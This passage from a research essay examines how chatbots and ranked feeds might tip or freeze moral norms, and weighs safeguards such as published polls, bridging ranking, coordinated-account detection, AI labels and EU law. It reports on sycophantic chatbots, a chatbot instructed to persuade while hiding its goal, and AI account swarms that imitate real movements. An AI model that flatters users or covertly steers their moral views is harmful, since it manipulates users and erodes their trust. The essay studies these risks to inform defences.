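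The simulation shows how a small difference in judgement, which might seem harmless in a single conversation, could have a large effect once a whole population adopts it. The models' judgements also differed on how to treat people whom others already look down on, which is the question most relevant to persecution. A rule that condemns anyone who helps an outcast is dangerous for the same reason as RTLM's threats against Hutu who refused to take part. However, the bad reputations in the simulation came from individuals' own conduct or from errors, not from group membership. Nearly all the models judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background that their names suggested.

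The 96% figure depends on everyone sharing an opinion of each person. When the simulated people formed their opinions separately, stern judging went from the best of the rules to nearly the worst, and cooperation almost disappeared. Image score did better because it ignores the recipient's reputation, which gives people less to disagree about. A single chatbot that everyone consulted might therefore increase cooperation by making people agree about each other, but it would also make the content of their shared judgement matter more.

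Pires and colleagues assumed that everyone consults the same model and fully adopts its opinion, and both assumptions are far from true today. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are also old, and versions of the same model sometimes produced quite different judgments, so we can't infer from the table which rule people would learn from current chatbots.

### Why the effects may stay small

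Rival systems may push people's estimates of participation in different directions. In the illustration, if half the population overestimated participation by 12 points and the other half underestimated it by 12, about 2% of people would end up taking part, instead of nearly everyone.

Competition could also isolate groups from one another. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that people who fear manipulation by other groups' AI may keep themselves and their children to systems that share their ideology. The country might then be hard to tip, but a single sect or movement would be easier, because its members would mostly see one another. The norms of a large enough movement could be dangerous even if everyone outside it rejected them.

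Effects on individuals also fade. In the large British experiments on political persuasion, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. If a person had the same persuasive conversation every month and the effects added up, the total would level off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. With weekly conversations, it would level off at about five times. Real effects probably don't add up this way, since people get used to an argument, and eight weeks of covert persuasion had almost no effect in Kalla's experiment. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* reports that climate sceptics who talked to ChatGPT showed small, inconsistent changes in their views, which tended to shrink over time.

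However, fading matters less for a norm than for an opinion, because in the threshold model the push has to last only until enough people have joined. A false impression that lasted a month could tip a norm if people joined within that month, but not if they needed a year to decide. Nobody knows how long a step in the model would take for a moral norm.

Distrust of AI offers some protection, although it made little difference to whether people followed moral advice from AI. It may protect people's perception of the norm more than their private judgement, because a person can take a chatbot's advice without regarding the chatbot as a member of the community whose approval counts.

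The norms already in force probably offer the most protection. Anyone a chatbot persuades to tolerate cruelty still has to face colleagues and relatives who don't. The same kind of social pressure kept groups choosing blue in the colour-choosing games. People also seldom change sides even on ordinary political questions. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite the money and effort spent on persuading them.

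### Could AI freeze norms instead?

Chatbots may do more to preserve existing arrangements than to overturn them. In a University of Waterloo study, six chatbots advised on trade-offs such as whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would slightly reduce clean energy output. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that they recommended a plan about 34% of the time when it was new and about 70% when it was already in place. Across 24 scenarios and 28,800 answers, differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

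The chatbots varied little on this point, so rival systems are less likely to cancel out one another's bias. But there was no strong sign of the bias when people asked for recipes or advice on home heating.

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports similar findings. Language models endorsed doing nothing in moral dilemmas more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. They were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could change their advice. A bias towards inaction should make a chatbot bad at recruiting people for a violent movement, but may also make it slow to recommend intervening when others are doing harm.

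A preference for existing policy slows a harmful change only until the change becomes policy, and then it favours keeping it. Forced sterilisation was a proposal in Germany in June 1933 and law by August. A chatbot with this bias might have advised against passing the law in June and against repealing it in August. This example is speculative, because the Waterloo scenarios concerned much milder trade-offs and a chatbot might well reject forced sterilisation in either case.

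Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a different way for AI to slow moral change. In their model, each person has an assistant that keeps a record of that person's values and gently pulls them back towards it. The record is always slightly out of date, because the assistant builds it from what the person valued in the past. Meanwhile, conditions change, and people gradually learn which values suit the new ones. If conditions change at a steady pace, a person's values trail behind by

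lag = (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w) steps

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record and w is how quickly the person learns. With the paper's default values (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone whose assistant exerts no pull. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces it to 24. An assistant that keeps up with its user therefore does less to hold the user back.

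The model also produces what the paper calls trust traps, in which people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if what they agree on no longer matches the world around them. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding how far the assistant's record differs from what the user now thinks.

The model treats adapting to current conditions as success, which is a serious limitation. A German doctor who kept to the old medical ethics after 1933 would count as badly adapted, and an assistant that helped them do so would count as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that resisting society can be morally necessary and say they make no claims about which values people should hold. Their result is better understood as a claim about speed, namely that personal assistants of this kind would delay both good and bad changes.

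The worry about frozen norms is still serious. People once defended slavery and honour killing as settled custom, and later generations were right to abandon them. If chatbots had learned their morality from the text of 1800 and most people had consulted them, abolitionists might have had a harder time. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises the similar concern that even a careful attempt to make AI truthful today could lock in the biases and assumptions of those who define the truth.

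AI could also hold some norms in place and tip others. A chatbot might pull private judgement back towards familiar views while a feed exaggerated how many people had abandoned them. The simulated populations that stayed with an option nobody preferred show that conduct can differ widely from private judgement, and such a population may be easy to tip with one convincing signal. The evidence that AI could hold norms in place is better in one respect than the evidence that it could tip them. Researchers have directly measured a bias towards familiar views in chatbots' answers, but they haven't shown that this bias changes what populations do.

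### What AI adds to the historical conditions

AI could contribute most to one side's control of the medium, one of the five conditions present in Germany and Rwanda when conduct changed fastest. If most people get advice and news through a few AI systems, whoever controls those systems has a kind of influence that used to require a broadcasting monopoly. Unlike radio, these systems can also answer objections and give each person a different argument.

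AI could also spread prejudice, though probably slowly, and make opponents of that prejudice seem fewer than they are. This might be enough to change the perceived norm for a while. But in a country where people can still meet, publish and vote, they have ways to find out that many others disagree.

In both countries, the state gave people permission to do harm, which neither chatbots nor feeds can do. A chatbot can tell someone that an attack would be justified, but the police may still arrest the attacker. The affirmative-action study suggests that official backing can matter even when it persuades nobody. After federal support for the policy changed, people's thresholds shifted, although their beliefs about it and how much they expected to benefit stayed the same. Janas and colleagues weren't studying persecution, and something else may have changed in the meantime, but the result fits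 the historical cases.

AI can't easily supply organised force either. Large-scale persecution has needed people to round up victims, guard them and kill them. Machines may reduce the number of willing people needed, especially for identifying and tracking victims, but someone with power still has to use them this way.

AI therefore looks most dangerous in a country that already meets several of the other conditions, because a modest push might be enough there. A government that already controls the police and the courts could take over the few AI systems that everyone consults, as Hitler's government took over the radio stations.

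## Which safeguards the evidence supports

The processes behind a rapid shift differ so much that no single safeguard could stop them all. An accurate poll might correct people's false beliefs about what their neighbours think, but it would not help someone a chatbot has privately persuaded. Researchers have run good field trials of some safeguards but not of others, including several popular ones.

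### Telling people what others really think

Pluralistic ignorance can last for decades if people never discuss the subject, so publishing what they privately think should weaken it. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested this in Riyadh, where by custom a husband often has the final word on whether his wife takes a job. They gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in groups of 30 from the same area and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% agreed. When paid to guess how many in their group had agreed, however, about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

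Half the men then learned the true figure for their group. Afterwards, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned to ask what had happened since.

| | Did not learn the figure | Learned the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the job-matching service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
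| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |

The increase in sign-ups came from men who had underestimated support. The researchers detected no rise in the number of wives who worked outside the home, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

A second experiment used company records instead of husbands' reports. A Saudi survey firm offered about 300 women a choice between phoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first read that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Among the women who read this, 33% chose the malls and 26% turned up for work there, compared with 18% and 15% of the others.

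The men might have exaggerated their support to please the researchers. To check, the researchers gave some men in the national survey a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, which hid their answer to any one statement. Support estimated this way was 80%, almost the same as when the men answered directly. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the underestimation but found a very different pattern on questions about how women's work affects the family. A correction that works for one opinion may therefore not work for a closely related one.

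These trials loosened a restriction that most of the men already disliked. Stopping a harmful norm from spreading is a different task, and an accurate poll helps only if people overestimate support for the norm. Suppose 30% of a town would tolerate driving out a minority. If residents think the figure is 50%, the poll lowers their estimate, but if they think it is 10%, the poll raises it, and people who want the minority gone learn that more of their neighbors would tolerate it than they thought.

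The Pittsburgh experiment suggests that news of local support can have this effect. The Dangerous Speech Project's *New Evidence on Elections and Norm Change* describes the same pattern just before the 2016 American election, among people who read that their state was certain to vote for Donald Trump.

A government could publish only the polls it expects to help, but people would eventually distrust its figures and draw conclusions from what it left out. Publishing every poll is more honest but sometimes more dangerous. A small anonymous survey could first establish which way people are mistaken, though using the results to decide what to publish would still be selective.

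The timing of a correction also matters. In the earlier illustration, which used invented thresholds and a 12-point overestimate, about 30% of people are taking part after eleven steps. If the overestimate is corrected then and people can drop out again, participation falls back to almost nothing. One step later, 54% are taking part, and a correction is too late because the true figure is high enough to draw in the rest.

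### Making dissent visible and safe

Someone may know that most people object to a practice and still not dare to object first. Seeing another person refuse can help, as it did in the laboratory when Asch's subjects had an ally and Milgram's saw other teachers refuse. Paluck tested whether a fictional example could have the same effect in Rwanda, ten years after the genocide (*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*).

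The radio drama *New Dawn* follows two neighbouring communities whose leaders push for violence. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, defying those leaders. Paluck randomly assigned 12 real communities to hear either this drama or one about health. Every month for a year, research assistants visited each community and played four 20-minute episodes to a group of 40 adults.

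The drama did little to change what listeners personally believed. They were no more likely than the health groups to think that bystanders share responsibility for violence. In discussions, they were more likely to say that "evil people" cause violence (17.4% versus 4.9%), although the drama taught that ordinary people become violent.

*New Dawn* listeners did become more willing to disagree in public. At the end of the year, Paluck gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes, and observers noted how members decided to share them. In the groups that had heard the health program, somebody usually proposed handing everything to the local authority and the others agreed. Observers recorded one dissenting opinion across the six health groups and seven across the six *New Dawn* groups.

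*Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda*, a summary from J-PAL, a research organisation that promotes randomised trials, describes how the groups also acted out caring for refugees from a neighbouring community. Of the health groups' 21 ideas, 16 involved asking the government or an aid organisation for help. All the groups that had heard *New Dawn* agreed to share what little they had.

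Paluck concludes that the drama changed perceived norms and behaviour more than beliefs. The evidence on behaviour is more convincing than the evidence on norms, even with such small numbers. One question about norms asked whether people should keep quiet when they disagree, and another asked whether participants told their own children to marry within their group. Answers to both changed, but neither question directly measures what participants thought other people did or approved of. Both sets of groups gave much the same answers to a question that came closer, on whether there was mistrust in the community.

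Listening together probably helped, because people could hear their neighbours cheer for the couple and call out in agreement. J-PAL is unsure whether the changes can last without institutions to back them.

Visible dissenters are also easy targets, and a radio drama could not have protected the Hutu who refused to join the killing in 1994. Dissent works as a safeguard mainly where courts, employers and professional bodies protect dissenters from punishment. When a machine passes on an order, an employer could also guarantee that the clerk who receives it can object to a person with the power to suspend it. It is reasonable to infer from Milgram's results that this would help, but it still needs to be tested.

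Dissent is not good in itself, either, since a person who defies a law that protects a minority is also dissenting. Paluck and Green, in *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution*, warn that too much deference may let leaders organise mass violence, but too little may leave a government unable to act.

### Changing what feeds reward

Ranking by engagement can favour posts that one side loves and the other hates. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. A simple version would multiply the two sides' approval rates:

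bridging score = a × b

A post approved by 90% of one side and 20% of the other scores 0.18, while a post approved by half of each side scores 0.25. If the feed ranked posts by average approval, the divisive post would rank higher, at 55% to 50%.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative. Participants gave their views on six topics before and after reading feeds of three posts. A bridging ranking increased agreement between the two sides in some cases. A feed personalised by engagement left people more polarised and less accurate than any other ranking did, yet participants rated its posts as more insightful. However, reading a few posts in one sitting is very different from using a platform for years.

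Stray and colleagues tested similar ideas on real feeds for months. One of their five rankings replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. On its own, this ranking had no statistically significant effect on hostility between the parties. Two other rankings each reduced hostility by just over 0.04 standard deviations. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news from a range of outlets.

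Promoting constructive posts without demoting anything had no significant effect, so demoting outrage may also be important, although the versions with and without demotion did not differ significantly. Users of the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on average, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them. The evidence that such rankings protect norms is even weaker, because they didn't detectably change people's estimates of support for partisan violence.

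Bridging could also encourage persecution, because it rewards whatever the two sides share, and they may share a dislike of a third group. If 60% of each party approved of a post calling a small minority criminals, the post would score 0.36, more than either post in the example above. Counting the minority as a third side would bring the score close to zero. But every group counted would then have a near-veto, and somebody would have to decide which groups to count.

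Letting users turn recommendations off avoids that decision, but turning them off may come too late. This seems to have happened in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, where users kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. A better switch might list the accounts a user found through recommendations and offer to unfollow them, but this is untested. Either switch would help only people who want a different feed, and the Copenhagen participants liked the polarising one.

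### Checking who is behind the accounts

Many safeguards against artificial accounts have been proposed, but hardly any have been tested. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for accounts that act too much alike to be independent, and to open this monitoring to public audit. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* presents this as an alternative to moderating posts one by one. The approach is attractive because nobody has to decide whether a post is true.

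But real movements also coordinate, with members sharing slogans and posting in bursts after an event. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 sudden campaigns on a platform are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fake ones and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. It would flag 9 fake campaigns and about 20 real ones, so roughly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but any detector has this problem when most campaigns are real. Schroeder and colleagues also expect operators to train swarms to imitate genuine movements, which would make the errors worse. They want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for dealing with mistakes.

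Proof of personhood means showing that a real person is behind an account, without necessarily revealing who. It makes fake accounts more expensive but doesn't eliminate them, because operators can hijack verified accounts or pay people for theirs. In the earlier example of the migrant camp, with 60 real commenters, an operator needed 24 fake accounts to raise apparent support to half. At an invented price of $10 per verified account, those accounts would cost $240. With 100,000 commenters and the same share of real support, the operator would need 40,000 accounts, at a cost of $400,000. Such checks would therefore protect a national debate much better than a small town's.

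Identity checks could also do serious harm. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity to speak safely. The first person to object to a persecution may post only if the police can't identify them, so a badly designed check could silence the dissent that makes it easier for others to refuse. One compromise would let people verify themselves and then post anonymously, with repeat checks to catch hijacked accounts.

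Outside audits matter because platforms have a reason to ignore fake accounts, which inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. But governments could use compulsory detection to punish platforms selectively. Schroeder and colleagues are especially wary of AI agents that post official counter-messages, which they call "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure".

### Labels, warnings and tests for chatbots

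Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Disclosure could matter a good deal for accounts whose influence depends on seeming human, but it appears to do little to make AI-written messages less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that AI-written messages about public policy persuaded Americans about as well with a label as without one.

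*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. A chatbot argued for a policy, having been instructed to persuade with facts and to hide that goal. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

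| What participants saw | Average movement towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98% in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. From the instructions, though, they learned that a campaign had set up the chatbot to change their minds. Lyu and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be persuasive on moral questions partly because people see them as having no motives or agenda. Reading the instructions should weaken that impression.

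About half of the shift in opinion remained despite the warning. The experiment covered policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so it can't show how well a warning would protect deeper moral convictions. People may also stop reading warnings once they see them everywhere.

Warnings about intent can hurt honest campaigns. Participants who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health ministry that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might get the same reaction, while a dishonest operator could avoid it by writing a false notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

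Developers can also test for sycophancy and persuasion before they release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the release. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to trials in which users seemed to like the new version.

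Companies treat persuasion differently and can change their policies at any time. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, bars them from flattering users or pursuing an agenda of their own by steering users. But in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to be handled by the Model Spec and its usage rules. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework for severe risks.

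Schroeder and colleagues propose a standard persuasion test for leading developers. A useful test for moral norms would measure whether a model can make people more tolerant of serious harm, whether the change lasts, and whether people come to think that others approve of it. But no company can test every model that people download and retrain.

Each of Lyu and colleagues' single-principle chatbots pushed all its users in the same direction. A chatbot that set out several moral views might avoid this, and Tomašev and colleagues also favour AI systems that are pluralistic and can adapt as values change. Whether setting out several views reduces a chatbot's influence on moral judgement is still untested, and doing so could backfire. If someone asks whether their town should drive out a minority, a balanced list of arguments implies that decent people disagree. The answer might then change the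 perceived norm without recommending anything.

### What European law covers

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, goes further than labels by banning AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". A similar ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

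These conditions fit fraud better than a shift in norms. A chatbot that makes people slightly more tolerant of cruelty has changed their judgement, but perhaps has not led any of them to a particular decision. If ten million users each moved by one point, the population would have changed, but it would be hard to show significant harm in any single case. The article also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to argue from the total effect. It is also unclear whether unintended sycophancy could count as "purposefully" manipulative.

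The Digital Services Act deals with feeds more directly. Under Article 34, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include any negative effects on fundamental rights and on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The companies must consider how recommender systems and inauthentic use contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to respond with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include changing their algorithms. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

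Neither article sets a maximum acceptable level of risk, and companies write their own assessments, which outside auditors then check. A platform could probably satisfy an auditor without asking its users what they think other people approve of. The definitions also don't fit chatbots well, because a private conversation is not a public platform, although a chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine.

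Enforcement of these duties has been slow. In December 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok over election risks, after suspected manipulation of its recommendations before Romania's annulled presidential vote. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act a year later, more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began to apply. It fined X €120 million over misleading checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, which are separate from the duties on systemic risk. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design. That case concerns systemic risk, but compulsive scrolling is a different problem from a change in moral norms. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5 of the AI Act, and several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them.

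### Who decides which norms to protect

Safeguards give someone influence over what other people consider normal, and that person may have bad values or be mistaken. Paluck notes that normative pressure through the media can promote ethnic violence as well as restrain it. Even *New Dawn*, a drama that taught listeners to question authority, couldn't mention Hutu and Tutsi because censorship ruled out direct references to ethnicity. In Saudi Arabia, a state workforce development fund paid for part of the research on women's employment. This doesn't make the results wrong, but another government could use the same method to publicise support for something much worse.

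A later, worse government could also take control of safeguards such as a register of verified users or a system for detecting coordinated accounts, just as the Nazis took control of German radio in 1933.

The model by Tomašev and colleagues suggests that a well-meant safeguard can preserve a bad norm. If chatbots had to defend the prevailing morality, they would have to defend honour killing wherever most people accepted it. Lyu and colleagues ask who should choose the principles that language models follow, a question that experiments on persuasion cannot answer.

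The objection is strongest against safeguards that promote or suppress particular opinions, such as official counter-messages. It is weaker against those that give people accurate information about their own situation, such as how many others agree with them or what instructions a chatbot is following. A practical test is whether people would still accept a safeguard if their opponents ran it. They would probably accept disclosure of a chatbot's instructions on those terms, but probably not a central register linking every account to a named person.

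Complete neutrality has a drawback too, because a chatbot or feed that treats persecution as one opinion among many does not protect the people being persecuted. A rule against promoting killing, injury, persecution or the removal of basic rights would not affect most moral disagreements. Someone would still have to interpret the rule, and people who persecute others usually describe their actions as self-defence.

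### The safeguards compared

The ratings below refer to evidence about norms and conduct, which is often weaker than the evidence about opinions.

| Safeguard | Process it interrupts | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing what people privately think | Hidden opinion | Good for women's work in Saudi Arabia, untested against a spreading harmful norm | Accurate figures can reveal support for harm |
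| Visible, protected dissent | Conformity and obedience | Moderate, from laboratory studies and a trial in 12 Rwandan communities | Dissenters need protection that a violent state won't give |
| Bridging-based ranking | Exaggerated hostility in feeds | Weak, with small or uncertain effects | Opposing sides may agree in disliking a third group |
| Switching recommendations off | Influence of ranked feeds | Weak, with no detectable effect on views on X | Users keep following the accounts they found |
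| Detecting coordinated accounts | Synthetic consensus | Weak, mostly proposals | Mistakes real movements for fake ones |
| Proof of personhood | Synthetic consensus | Weak, mostly proposals | Threatens anonymity and gives small communities little protection |
| Labelling chatbots as AI | Persuasion by chatbots | Good evidence that it does not reduce persuasion | Users already know |
| Disclosing a chatbot's purpose and instructions | Covert persuasion | One good trial on policy opinions, none on norms | Depends on honest disclosure |
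| Testing models before release | Persuasion and sycophancy | Tests can detect both, but their protective effect is unknown | Misses models that users retrain |
| Presenting several moral views | Many users adopting one model's outlook | Untested | Can make persecution look like an open question |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Harmful manipulation | No direct evidence on norms | Small shifts across many people may not count as significant harm |
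| Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act | Risks from feeds and fake accounts | No direct evidence on norms | Companies assess themselves and enforcement is slow |
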